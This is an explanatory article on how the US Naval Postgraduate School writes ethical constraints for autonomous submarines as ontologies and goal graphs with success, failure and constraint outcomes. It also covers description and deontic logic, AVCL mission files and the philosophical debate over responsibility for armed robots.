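# Encoding ethical constraints in ontologies for autonomous robot missions

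## Ontologies, robot missions and ethical constraints

An autonomous robot carries out a task without a person steering it from moment to moment. Survey submarines, drones and driverless vehicles all do this to some degree. Someone still has to give the robot orders that cover both the task and the limits on how the robot may do it. For instance, a submarine might have to search a stretch of seabed while keeping clear of shipping lanes.

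Ethical constraints are limits meant to prevent harm or unlawful conduct. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) give no-fly zones, time limits and the need for permission as examples. They are concerned with unintended killing as well as deliberate force, since an unarmed vehicle can still sink a boat by running into it.

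A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, has worked on robot submarines for several decades. The group writes a mission's goals and constraints in a formal vocabulary, or ontology, and then has a program check the orders for gaps and contradictions before the robot leaves. Its Mission Execution Ontology is probably the most fully documented attempt at this. The group's standard example is a robot submarine that searches an area, takes an environmental sample, searches a second area, meets another vehicle and goes home.

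### What an ontology is

Philosophers use "ontology" for the study of what exists, but the word has a narrower meaning in computing. *A Review and Comparison of Ontology-based Approaches to Robot Autonomy*, by Olivares-Alarcos, Beßler and colleagues, starts from the computer scientist Tom Gruber's 1993 definition, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". Such a specification amounts to a written agreement about what the terms of a field mean. The paper illustrates why robots need one with the advice to grasp objects by their handles, which one robot can pass to another only if the software on both defines "grasp", "object" and "handle" the same way.

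The smallest statement in such an ontology is a triple, which has a subject, a relation and an object. Five triples are enough to describe a robot with a problem:

- Robot1 isA Vehicle
- Robot1 hasGoal Goal1
- Goal1 takesPlaceIn AreaA
- AreaA overlaps Zone7
- Zone7 isA NoGoZone

Robot1, Goal1, AreaA and Zone7 are individuals, the particular things the ontology is about. Vehicle and NoGoZone are classes, or kinds of thing. The words in the middle are relations. One of them, isA, puts an individual into a class. General rules, or axioms, make this list more than a database. Suppose the ontology contains three of them. Anything that takes place in an area overlapping a no-go zone is a forbidden goal. Anything a vehicle has as its goal is a permitted goal. Nothing is both permitted and forbidden.

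A reasoner, a program that works out what follows from an ontology, can now combine the statements. Zone7 is a no-go zone and AreaA overlaps it, so Goal1, which takes place in AreaA, is forbidden. But Robot1 has Goal1 as its goal, so Goal1 is also permitted. The reasoner reports a contradiction, although no single triple mentions anything forbidden.

Description logic is the family of formal languages in which people usually write such rules. The first rule above looks like this:

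∃takesPlaceIn.(∃overlaps.NoGoZone) ⊑ ForbiddenGoal

The symbol ∃ means "some" and ⊑ means "is a kind of", so the line means that anything taking place in something that overlaps a no-go zone is a forbidden goal. Description logics are deliberately less expressive than general mathematical logic. In exchange, most are decidable, which Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues explain as meaning that a method exists for determining whether any given formula follows from the theory. A query in an undecidable language might never return an answer, which is a problem for a safety check.

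OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is the standard language for ontologies based on description logic. It is a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium and is not specific to robots. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (2024) lists several reasoners that work with OWL, including Pellet, HermiT and FaCT++. The naval group used Prolog, an older logic programming language, before moving to OWL. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) report that they eventually rejected Prolog for validation because it was potentially undecidable.

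OWL follows the open-world assumption, under which an unstated fact is unknown rather than false. If a planner omits the fourth triple, the contradiction disappears, but the reasoner has not shown that AreaA is clear of the zone. Prolog makes the closed-world assumption, so it would treat the missing overlap as no overlap. Neither approach detects the omission, so a mission check needs another way to find what the orders leave out.

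### Three levels of control

Once orders pass a logical check, the robot still has to turn them into physical actions, such as moving a rudder. The naval group divides this work among three levels of software, an arrangement that dates back to *The Rational Behavior Model* (1993), a dissertation from the school. The model follows the chain of command on a crewed submarine.

| Level | What it settles | Counterpart on a ship | In the search mission |
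|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Which goal comes next | Commanding officer | Search Area A, then take a sample |
| Tactical | How to carry out the current goal | Watch officers | Plan a route and sweep the area |
| Execution | Control of motors and sensors | Junior crew | Turn the rudder 30 degrees left |

The strategic level is the simplest of the three to write down. It holds a diagram of goals called the mission graph, and moves from one goal to the next depending on how the last one ended. It contains nothing about sonar or steering, so an officer who does not program can read it.

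Brutzman and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that most questions of ethical control also belong at this level, where a human commander would deal with them, but that the higher-level reasoning works only if the lower levels work properly. A constraint set at the top therefore has to hold at all three levels. Suppose the orders require the submarine to stay 1,000 metres from any ship. The strategic level holds this rule, along with the goal to pursue if the submarine cannot keep to it. The tactical level has to plan a route that respects the distance and keep checking that route against the latest estimate of where the ships are. That estimate comes from sensors run by the execution level. If the sonar detects ships only at 800 metres, the submarine will break the rule before its software can respond, even though the orders were correctly worded.

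### Explicit orders in place of machine moral reasoning

In the naval group's approach, people write ethical limits into the robot's orders. The software on board tests whether each limit still holds and follows a prepared instruction when one is about to fail. The group rejects the alternative of giving the robot general principles, such as "avoid unnecessary harm", and having its software work out what they require in each new situation. The precept on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* project page is that commanders should have confidence that robots "will do what they are told to do" and will not do what they are told not to do.

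The argument for this starts from Brutzman and colleagues' view that only human beings can bear moral responsibility. They conclude that any failure by a robot must be traceable to a particular person, whether a programmer, manufacturer, operator or commander. It is fair to blame that person only for outcomes they could reasonably foresee, so the robot must be predictable. A commander can predict a robot's behavior far more easily if it follows a short list of goals and limits than if it reasons from principles. In the 2017 paper, Brutzman and colleagues therefore want one legally culpable individual to answer for the correctness and ethics of the mission definition.

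An ontology is itself a set of general rules from which a program draws conclusions, but in the naval scheme the reasoner runs before launch and a person sees the result. Rules that contradict one another are dangerous because, in classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Before launch, such a mistake produces an error message on a planner's screen, whereas a robot that derived its actions from its rules while at sea could act on the mistake.

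The 2022 paper also compares the approach with several alternatives. Some researchers train or plan with numerical rewards, but Brutzman and colleagues object that a large enough reward for the mission could outweigh the reward for behaving ethically. Others have a program look up similar past cases and reason by analogy, which fails if the search misses the right precedent. Brutzman and colleagues view answer set programming more favorably. This form of logic programming can represent conflicting ethical priorities and reason about which should prevail, though they suspect that commanders would find the detailed encodings hard to read.

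That last comparison shows a drawback of explicit orders. The naval scheme cannot weigh one duty against another, and it explicitly assumes that the mission plan has already resolved such conflicts. It also assumes that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise when a breach is imminent. Both are large assumptions. If the planner did not foresee a lifeboat drifting inside a no-go zone, the robot has a rule against entering and no instruction to help.

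The group's second reason in 2017 was that morality-based artificial intelligence was "undemonstrated". This reason has weakened more than the argument from responsibility, now that language models can generate long discussions of moral dilemmas. It is less clear whether they are predictable enough to judge a mission, but a small experiment offers some evidence. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) paired an ontology with language models to assess whether an underwater vehicle could do a job. Rules in the ontology inferred the vehicle's capabilities from its parts. A model then compared these with the mission's requirements and classified the mission as fully possible, partly possible or impossible.

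The mission was to inspect and map a structure and then test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. One version of the vehicle lacked the mechanical arm for the anode test, so the right answer was "partly possible". GPT-OSS, the best of the three models, gave that answer in all five runs when it had the ontology's list of mission requirements, and in two of five without it. Without the list, the models tended to answer that the whole mission was possible. This is decent evidence that written requirements help, but when the vehicle had everything it needed, the list made two of the models worse. Llama3 fell from five correct answers in five to three, and Qwen2.5 from three to one. Five runs are too few to rank the models. Still, an ordinary program that compared the required capabilities with the vehicle's would have returned the same answer every time, and the naval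 group wants that repeatability.

### Armed robots and the problem of responsibility

The demand for an accountable human comes from a longer dispute about weapons. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) gives the best-known argument for one side. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires someone to be justly responsible for the deaths that occur in it. He then imagines an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who is to blame. The programmers could neither predict nor control what the machine would choose after it had learned from experience. The commanding officer's orders did not determine its choice. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Since none of them can be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that it is unethical to send such weapons to war.

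In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin expects that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, because they need not shoot first to protect themselves and have no fear or anger to cloud their judgement. He cites a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. If robots could do better, even imperfectly, fewer civilians would die, and Arkin thinks that goal is worth pursuing vigorously. His proposal includes an "ethical governor", a component that checks a lethal action against encoded rules before the robot takes it. He describes the work as very preliminary, and says the unsolved problems include telling combatants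 from civilians and making clear who is responsible.

Arkin's and Sparrow's claims do not directly contradict each other, because Arkin's is about how many people robots would wrongly kill and Sparrow's is about whether anyone would be accountable for those deaths. A robot could therefore meet Arkin's standard even if no one were accountable for the people it wrongly killed.

The naval group tries to satisfy Sparrow's condition without giving up the robot, and his paper leaves some room for this. He grants that weapons which merely pursue a target without immediate human control raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He also accepts that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the problem for a while, although he expects the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to force humans out of the decision. A robot that steps through goals a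 commander has read and approved seems closer to his long-range artillery than to his bomber. The approach is weakest where it relies on the robot's perception. Sparrow describes a pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile, and he asks whether the pilot is to blame if the marking was wrong. A commander who writes "do not approach civilian vessels" similarly depends on the software that decides which vessels are civilian.

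### When a constraint can be checked

A constraint can be checked on three occasions, and the naval group's procedure covers the first two before the robot leaves. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report for the defence company Raytheon, describes the procedure. Planners write the orders in an ontology that people and machines can both read, test them for logical coherence, and then try them in simulation. They repeat these steps until the orders are ready to use.

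A logical check before the mission can reveal that a goal lies inside the no-go zone, or that the vehicle cannot determine its position. A simulation that models the current can reveal that the submarine will be carried over the boundary during a wide turn, which the logical check cannot detect because it does not model motion.

Finally, constraints can be checked while the robot runs. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a recent example from outside the naval group, uses social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules to steer a working system so that it stays within an ethically acceptable region of its possible states. For the submarine, a run-time check means repeatedly comparing its position with the boundary of the zone and turning away in time. This is the only check that deals with the vehicle's actual position, though it relies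 on instruments that drift under water.

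## Writing a mission as goals with three possible outcomes

All of these checks need orders that a person can read and a program can follow. In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2018) build such orders in stages. They begin with the kind of list an officer might hand to a human crew:

1. Search Area A.
2. Take an environmental sample from Area A.
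3. Search Area B.
4. Go to Area C and meet a second vehicle.
5. Return to the recovery position.

A human crew could work from this list even though it has no instructions for a failed task. If the sampling gear jams, the crew can radio for advice or use their own judgement. An autonomous submarine is often out of radio contact, and the naval group does not want its software to exercise judgement, so the orders have to specify in advance what to do if a task fails.

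The next version gives each item one next step for success and another for failure. If the search of Area A succeeds, the submarine takes the sample, and if the search fails, it moves on to Area B. After taking the sample it also goes to Area B, but if it cannot get one, it heads straight home. It goes from Area B to the rendezvous and then returns, whether or not it succeeds at either place. The mission is complete if the submarine reaches the recovery position and aborted if it does not.

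From this point on, Brutzman and colleagues call the items goals instead of tasks, because the mission no longer depends on every one of them. "Mission complete" means only that the submarine came home, so it can finish with that result even after failing both searches and missing the rendezvous.

### Separating a breach from a failure

Neither exit, success or failure, was designed for ethical limits. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) counted any breach of these limits as a failure of the goal. This stops the robot, but it then follows the same orders as if it had searched the area and found nothing. The 2013 paper suggested a third exit as a possible improvement, and the 2018 paper adopts it. A goal now ends when it succeeds, when it fails, or when the submarine is about to break a constraint.

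The third outcome is useful because failure and constraint outcomes often call for different next steps. Finding nothing in Area A is no reason to skip Area B, so failure leads to the second search. But if the submarine stops searching because it no longer knows its position accurately enough, a second search would run into the same problem. In the group's test runs, a constraint outcome in Area A leads directly to the rendezvous. The third outcome adds no logical power, since a planner could get the same effect from two yes-or-no questions in a row, first whether the goal succeeded and then, if it did not, whether a constraint was the reason.

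A constraint outcome can also occur when nothing has gone wrong with the task. The submarine may be able to finish its search by crossing a shipping lane, but its orders forbid it. In the 2022 paper, Brutzman and colleagues use "failure" only for problems the vehicle cannot recover from. An engine that does not start at the first attempt has not failed in this sense, because the goal is still under way.

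Separate exits also help after the mission. In 2013 the group hoped these exits would let investigators trace which ethical limits had taken effect, and perhaps confirm that the robot had obeyed the law. If both endings share one exit, investigators cannot tell from a record of the exits whether the search found nothing or the submarine abandoned it at the edge of a shipping lane.

However, each goal has only one exit for all of its constraints. The example mission has six constraints, ranging from navigation accuracy to distance from other ships. A submarine goes on to the same next goal whether it stops because a ship is passing or because its equipment has failed. A planner could add an exit for each constraint, but this would soon clutter a graph that was drawn to be easy to read.

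### The Mission Execution Automaton

To reason about these graphs exactly, the group defines a formal machine, the Mission Execution Automaton (MEA):

M = (Q, Γi, Γr, b, δ, γ, q0, F)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The finite set of states the machine can be in | Goals 1 to 5, Complete, Abort |
| Γi | The commands it can send to the tactical level | Search A, sample A, search B, rendezvous, return, and the blank b |
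| Γr | The replies it can receive | s (success), f (failure), c (constraint) |
| b | A blank command, which starts nothing | Sent in Complete and Abort |
| γ | The rule that gives the command for each state | γ(Goal 1) = search A |
| δ | The rule that gives the next state | δ(Goal 1, s) = Goal 2 |
| q0 | The starting state | Goal 1 |
| F | The final states | Complete, Abort |

In symbols, γ: Q → Γi, so every state has exactly one command. The other rule, δ: (Q \ F) × Γr → Q, gives each non-final state exactly one successor for each of the three replies. The set Γi could be infinite, since there are infinitely many areas a submarine might search. But a mission has finitely many states, each with one command, so it uses only finitely many commands.

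For the example, δ fits in a small table. The two starred entries are assumptions modelled on Goal 1, and the rest follow the group's orders and test runs.

| Current state | s | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1: search A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| Goal 2: sample A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 4* |
| Goal 3: search B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 4* |
| Goal 4: rendezvous | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
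| Goal 5: return | Complete | Abort | Abort |

One of the example's six constraints requires all safety equipment to work from launch to recovery. Suppose that the submarine's emergency beacon breaks for good while it is searching Area A. The machine then runs as follows:

1. It starts in q0, which is Goal 1. Since γ(Goal 1) = search A, it sends that command and waits.
2. The tactical level detects the broken beacon and replies c. δ(Goal 1, c) = Goal 4.
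3. γ(Goal 4) = rendezvous. The beacon is still broken, so the reply is c again. δ(Goal 4, c) = Goal 5.
4. γ(Goal 5) = return. The reply is c once more. δ(Goal 5, c) = Abort.
5. γ(Abort) = b. The blank command starts nothing and brings no reply, so the machine stops.

One of the group's own test runs contains this sequence of replies, but there a person simply typed "constraint" three times. When the replies have a physical cause, the result is alarming, because a rule meant to keep the mission safe cancels the journey home and leaves the submarine in Area A with no further goal. Software below the strategic level determines what it does next, such as surfacing or drifting.

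The definition allows a repair. The group extends the machine with a set of constraints C and a function τ that lists the constraints in force in each state, and the commands carry those constraints. Removing the safety-equipment rule from τ(Goal 5) would let the submarine go home with a broken beacon. A commander has to decide whether it should, but anyone who traces the run on paper will see the question before launch. The group's later graphs also treat the final states more carefully. In *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases*, Brutzman and McGhee (2019) give unexpected problems their own final state, in which the vehicle halts and awaits further orders.

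The group presents the MEA as a generalization of the Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which has a finite set of states and an endless tape for memory. The MEA replaces the tape with an outside agent. The agent can be a robot, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, and the strategic level runs the same way with each, as long as the agent answers with one of the three replies.

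A general program called the Mission Execution Engine steps through whatever graph it is given. The group's Prolog version is 14 lines long, five of which handle communication with a human tester, and the orders for the example take another 28 lines. The design does not depend on Prolog, since a separate Python version runs inside COMBATXXI, a combat simulation that the US Army and Marine Corps use for analysis.

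### Goal 1 in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language

The group stores its missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL). Duane Davis, a member of the group, developed it in a 2006 dissertation, *Design, implementation and testing of a common data model*, because each type of vehicle had its own data format and could not easily share missions with others. AVCL is a form of XML, a plain-text format that puts a named tag around each piece of data. With the search from the 2018 paper and the branch labels of the current version, a shortened Goal 1 looks like this:

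```xml
<Goal id="goal1" title="Search Area A"
      nextOnSuccess="goal2"
      nextOnFailure="goal3"
      nextOnException="goal4">
  <Search datumType="area" requiredPD="0.8"/>
  <OperatingArea>
    <!-- rectangle, 500 m by 3000 m, off Monterey -->
    <DepthBlock minimum="25" maximum="75"/>
  </OperatingArea>
</Goal>
```

The submarine is to search the rectangle at a depth of 25 to 75 metres, with a 0.8 probability of detecting a target. The file contains no route or speed because the tactical level determines them. The three "next" labels are the first row of the table for δ. "Exception" is AVCL's term for the constraint outcome.

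That third label is a fairly recent addition. The Naval Postgraduate School's reference page for goals in version 2.1, *complexType agendaGoalElementType*, has only success and failure, while the page of the same name for version 3.1 has all three. The version history in the school's *element AVCL* dates version 2.1 to November 2012 and version 3.1 to July 2022.

XML files can come with a schema, a separate file that specifies which tags and values are allowed. A standard program compares a mission with the schema and reports any mismatch. For a search goal, the Naval Postgraduate School's *complexType searchElementType* requires a detection figure between 0 and 100 and a datum type of either "point" or "area". A planner who leaves out the figure or misspells "area" gets an error. The school's *element DepthBlock* requires both a minimum and a maximum depth, so a planner who gives only a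 minimum also gets an error. The most useful check is that each branch points to an identifier that exists in the file, so a failure branch to "goal7" in a mission with five goals does not pass.

Many mistakes still pass validation. For example, the schema accepts both 0.8 and 80 as the detection figure because both lie between 0 and 100. It calls this type of number a percentage, so software that took the label literally would read 0.8 as less than one percent and might end the search almost immediately. A planner who means 50 metres and types 75 also produces a valid file. The check on branches is weaker than it looks because XML requires only that some element have the identifier. In AVCL, a depth band can have one too, so a success branch could lead to a depth band instead of a goal.

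Missing branches are more worrying, because the success, failure and exception branches are all optional. If a goal has no success or failure branch, the mission counts as complete when the goal ends that way. In version 3.1, the note on the exception branch repeats the wording for failure, so it is unclear what happens when a planner forgets only the exception branch. If the same default applies, a submarine that was about to enter a forbidden area would end its mission as "complete". Version 3.1 is also more permissive than 2.1 in other ways. It makes a goal's operating area optional, where 2.1 required one, and it allows empty goals, which the vehicle skips. Schema validation checks only a mission's form, and the group built its ontology partly to check meaning as well.

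AVCL is also in tension with one of the group's own principles. Brutzman and colleagues argued in 2018 that nothing should be able to change the meaning of orders between approval and execution. In their view, it is not enough for a commander to understand a version that software later translates into vehicle commands. Yet the Naval Postgraduate School's *Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL) References* promotes AVCL as directly convertible to and from many robots' own command languages. This is very useful for sharing missions, but any conversion after approval is the kind of translation Brutzman and colleagues object to, and it requires the commander who signed the AVCL file to trust the converter as well.

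### Why the group gave up rule-based reasoning

The orders for the group's first submarine, Phoenix, were a set of Prolog rules and facts rather than a mission graph. Its software started a mission by running a query to find whether there was any way to carry out the mission, given those rules and facts and the mission's goals. Prolog worked backwards from the goals to facts that would support them, and the submarine's actions were a side effect of that search. If Prolog found no answer, the mission aborted. Phoenix completed all its missions in the water this way, but the group was bothered that it could not prove beforehand that a given mission was correct.

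In the 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues trace the problem to Prolog's use of predicate logic, the logic of statements about "all" and "some". They conclude that mission control based on predicate logic cannot, in general, be proved correct for a given mission. Their conclusion rests on the undecidability of predicate logic, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed in 1936.

The undecidability result applies to predicate logic as a whole, but a particular mission may need very little of it. The example involves five goals, three areas and two vehicles. If the rules mention only those, a program can check every combination and is certain to finish. The group's own ontology also consists of general rules, written in a description logic, and most description logics are decidable. Undecidability is therefore a good argument against unrestricted Prolog, but not against rules in general.

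It also applies to the group's alternative. Turing's proof was about Turing machines, and an MEA in its general form is at least as powerful as one. The group makes its missions testable by forbidding loops in the top-level graph and not using the machine's tape. Restricting a rule-based system could make it decidable too.

Two supporting arguments are weaker still. The group appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but that theorem concerns systems that can express a certain amount of arithmetic, which a mission of five goals does not need. The group also warns of contradictory rules, but this danger hardly applies to Prolog. Its basic rules can state only that something holds if other things hold, not that something is false, so they cannot contradict one another. A Prolog program is more likely to go wrong by searching forever, or by settling on the first answer it finds, which depends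 on the order in which the programmer listed the rules. This dependence on order does support the group's case, since two planners could write the same rules in a different order and get different missions.

The practical argument is much stronger and does not depend on a theorem. In a loop-free graph of five goals, every route ends after at most five replies, so a person can follow each one by hand. The group reports that it used this method to prove the missions of its second submarine, Aries, correct "by exhaustion of all possible outcomes". Graphs are also easier to revise safely, because a change to one branch affects only the routes that pass through it, whereas a new rule can change what a reasoner concludes anywhere in the mission.

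A small slip in the 2013 paper shows why this matters. Under the paper's written rule, a submarine that cannot ethically search Area A should go to Goal 4, the rendezvous, but in the printed test run it goes to Area B. This may be only a numbering error. Still, people who had worked on the mission for years missed it, and a reader can find it in a minute because the run is only a few lines long.

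However, whether exhaustive testing is practical depends on the graph's size. The 2013 paper claims it only for graphs without loops and "of reasonable complexity". A graph with hundreds of goals would be as decidable as one with five, but nobody could check it by hand.

Exhaustive testing also covers only the order of the goals and takes the replies from the tactical level as given. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the 2018 paper. One way to carry out Goal 1 is to divide Area A into cells. The submarine moves into an unexplored cell, checks it for the target, and backs out when it has nowhere new to go, marking the cell it left as an obstacle. The procedure loops and must remember where the obstacles are, so nobody can test it on every possible seabed. Brutzman and colleagues reply that a breakdown in the procedure is another cause of goal failure, and the graph already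 has a branch for that. If the procedure runs too long, a time-out ends it and reports a failure.

This works for a search that hangs or gives up, but not for one that misses a corner of the area and reports success, or one that fails to notice a ship and never reports a constraint. The same problem can arise when artificial intelligence carries out individual goals. The group allows this because the top-level graph accounts for all three outcomes, but if a goal reports the wrong outcome, the mission follows the wrong branch.

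### Loops and time-outs

In the 2018 paper, top-level graphs may not contain loops or goals that no route can reach, and only the final states may have no way out. The ban on loops makes it easy to show that a mission ends, because no goal can occur twice. If each goal has a time limit, the mission cannot last longer than the sum of the limits. For example, five goals with two-hour limits can take at most ten hours.

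Work at sea often consists of repetition, though. A vehicle that tracks a lifeboat has to keep looking for it until help arrives, and nobody can say beforehand how many times. By 2022 the group had relaxed the ban and allowed loops, provided that planners add time-outs to ensure that the mission finishes. The 2020 report has a longer list of stopping conditions:

- a maximum number of repetitions
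- diminishing returns, such as a search that has stopped finding anything new
- a deadline
- low power
- damage or a software fault
- danger to friendly forces
- an order from a human

Of these conditions, only the repetition limit and the deadline are sure to take effect on a vehicle that is working normally and has power to spare. A search might keep finding new things, and a human might never send the order.

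The time-out also has to apply to any loop as a whole. Suppose a planner changes the example so that a failed search of Area A leads to another search of the same area. A two-hour limit on the goal would not stop this loop, because each search could fail after an hour and start again until the battery runs down.

If the limit is three attempts, the loop is equivalent to a graph with three copies of Goal 1 in a row, so a person can still try every route, though there are more of them. With a deadline, the number of attempts depends on how quickly each one ends. The mission will still finish, but there is no longer a short, fixed list of routes to try. Relaxing the ban this way still guarantees that missions end, but it loses some of the proof by exhaustion, which was the best argument for using graphs.

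The strategic level can't enforce a deadline for the whole loop because it has no clock and responds only to the three replies. One solution is to write the deadline as a constraint, which the tactical level can test against real time. In 2020 the group recommended expressing all the stopping conditions as constraints in future work. Planners would then have to choose carefully which goals the deadline covers. If it applied to the whole mission, a submarine that ran out of time in Area A would get the constraint reply to every remaining goal, including the return, and the mission would abort just as it did with the broken beacon.

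## Turning ethical rules into conditions a robot can test

The constraint exit in a mission graph is useful only if the submarine's software can predict a breach. An experienced captain knows roughly what "keep well clear of other ships" requires, but a program needs a quantity to measure and a value to compare it with. Engineers can write such rules in several ways, from simple true-or-false tests to detailed vocabularies of norms, violations and responsibility. The more detailed methods preserve more of the original rule but depend on more facts that a robot may be unable to establish.

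### The six constraints of the example mission

In their 2018 paper, Brutzman and colleagues attach six constraints to the search-and-sample mission.

| | Constraint | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Navigation accuracy stays within acceptable limits | Whole mission |
| 2 | All safety equipment works | Whole mission |
| 3 | All mission systems work | Goals 1 to 3 |
| 4 | The submarine stays 1,000 m from shipping lanes or at least 20 m deep | Goals 1 to 4 |
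| 5 | The submarine can detect surface vessels within 5,000 m | Whole mission |
| 6 | The submarine keeps at least 1,000 m from any surface vessel it detects | Individual goals |

The fourth constraint is already close to a line of code:

(distance from lane ≥ 1,000 m) or (depth ≥ 20 m)

If the submarine is 500 metres from a lane and 30 metres deep, the condition is true because its second half is true, but at a depth of 10 metres the condition would be false. Goal 1 keeps the submarine between 25 and 75 metres deep, so its distance from the lane does not affect the condition during the search.

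The distance matters when the submarine surfaces. Satellite navigation does not work under water, so the submarine's estimate of its position gets worse until it surfaces for a fix. Surfacing near a lane breaks constraint 4, but staying down eventually breaks constraint 1. The submarine can satisfy both if it moves 1,000 metres away from the lane before its position error grows too large. Software that tests the two conditions one at a time will not find this solution, so the tactical level has to plan for it.

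Constraint 1 is not yet testable, because "acceptable limits" has no number. A planner might replace it with "estimated position error ≤ 50 m". Constraint 5 concerns what the submarine can detect rather than what it does. It is needed because constraint 6 covers only vessels that the submarine has detected, so a submarine with a dead sonar would never break constraint 6. Constraint 5 is hard to test because an empty sonar display may mean that there are no ships nearby or that the sonar is missing them. The software would have to check something else, such as the sonar's self-test and its expected range in the current water conditions.

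Constraint 6 also shows why planners have to choose which goals a rule applies to. If the second vehicle is waiting at the surface, it is a surface vessel too, so a submarine that must stay 1,000 metres from surface vessels may be unable to complete the rendezvous.

Many other limits take the same form:

- **Time limit:** time since the goal began ≤ 2 hours
- **Permission:** the operator has approved this goal
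- **Rule of engagement:** (target confirmed hostile) and (commander has approved) and (area confirmed clear of civilians)

Rules of engagement are military orders on when and how force may be used. Brutzman and colleagues want planners to write these rules, and the traffic rules for ships, as combinations of tests that use no vague terms and have definite answers.

The wording of a condition matters most when information is missing. If the radio fails, an armed vehicle cannot determine whether its commander has approved an attack. A two-valued test must still count the approval as true or false, and "false" is the safe choice because the vehicle then holds its fire. The condition "no civilians detected" is unsafe because a vehicle with a blocked camera detects nobody, which makes the condition true. "Area confirmed clear of civilians" would be false for the same vehicle. A careful planner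 therefore words each condition for an attack so that missing information makes it false.

### Working out when a breach is imminent

To recognise a coming breach, the software has to estimate how much time is left. Suppose the submarine is stationary and detects a ship 5,000 metres away, heading straight for it at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots). The ship has to cover 4,000 metres before it breaks the 1,000-metre standoff:

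(5,000 m − 1,000 m) ÷ 10 m/s = 400 s

Whether nearly seven minutes is enough depends on the submarine's speed. If the ship holds its course and the submarine takes the best escape route, their closest distance will be the range when the submarine starts to move, multiplied by the submarine's speed and divided by the ship's. A submarine with a top speed of 2 metres per second gets 5,000 × 2/10 = 1,000 metres, exactly the required standoff. If it waits one minute, the range falls to 4,400 metres and the ship passes at 880 metres. For this submarine, a breach is imminent as soon as the ship appears, even though 400 seconds remain. A submarine with a top speed of 4 metres per second can wait until the ship is 2,500 metres away, which is 250 seconds later.

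The same rule therefore needs a different trigger for each vehicle. A breach is imminent when the time left is no longer than the time the vehicle needs to avoid it, plus a margin for error. If the margin is too wide, the submarine will abandon searches because of ships that would have passed well clear, and if it is too narrow, it will turn away too late.

Some breaches give no warning. An emergency beacon can fail suddenly, for example, and the constraint outcome then shows a breach that has already happened. After that, a true-or-false test can only keep returning "false".

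### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The condition "distance ≥ 1,000 m" describes a state of affairs but does not mark it as required. If a planner gives a reasoner the axiom that the submarine always stays at least 1,000 metres away, then adds the fact that it is 900 metres away, the reasoner reports a contradiction. It does so even though the rule and the measurement are both correct and the submarine has only broken the rule.

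Deontic logic avoids this by separating what is the case from what ought to be. Its standard version adds two symbols to ordinary logic:

- □P means that P is obligatory.
- ◇P means that P is permitted.
- □¬P means that P is forbidden, since ¬ means "not".

The usual way to explain these symbols is to imagine a set of ideal worlds in which everyone obeys every rule. P is obligatory if it is true in all of them and permitted if it is true in at least one. "The submarine ought to keep its distance" and "the submarine has not kept its distance" can then both be true, because the first is about the ideal worlds and the second is about the actual one. Under a further axiom, □P → ◇P, everything obligatory is also permitted. This axiom guarantees that at least one ideal world exists, so a set of rules that nobody could obey in full counts as contradictory.

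In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that robots should perform only actions that a program can prove permissible under an ethical code chosen by people. In their example, two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. The first looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. It could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money.

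Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four possible outcomes. The best is that neither robot does harm. Delaying a painkiller is bad, ending life support is worse, and doing both is worst. They then compare four ethical codes, called J, J*, O and O*.

| Code | First robot | Second robot | Outcome if both robots obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Must end life support | No rule | Worst or second worst |
| J* | Must end life support | Must delay painkiller | Worst |
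| O | No rule | Must not delay painkiller | Best or second worst |
| O* | Must not end life support | Must not delay painkiller | Best |

The original version used a specialised logic with symbols for an agent bringing something about. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) rewrote it in standard deontic logic and then translated that into description logic, which underlies OWL. The translation treats worlds as individuals and adds a relation, r, that links a world to its ideal worlds. □P becomes ∀r.P, "P holds in every ideal world", and ◇P becomes ∃r.P, "P holds in some ideal world".

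Furbach and colleagues gave the result to Hyper, a theorem prover, which is a program that searches for proofs. To find out whether O* guarantees the best outcome, they had Hyper look for a contradiction in the opposite assumption:

1. Suppose O* is in force and some ideal world lacks the best outcome.
2. In that world, as in every ideal world under O*, the first robot does not end life support and the second does not delay the painkiller.
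3. By the ranking of outcomes, a world in which neither robot does harm has the best outcome.
4. This contradicts step 1, so no such world exists.

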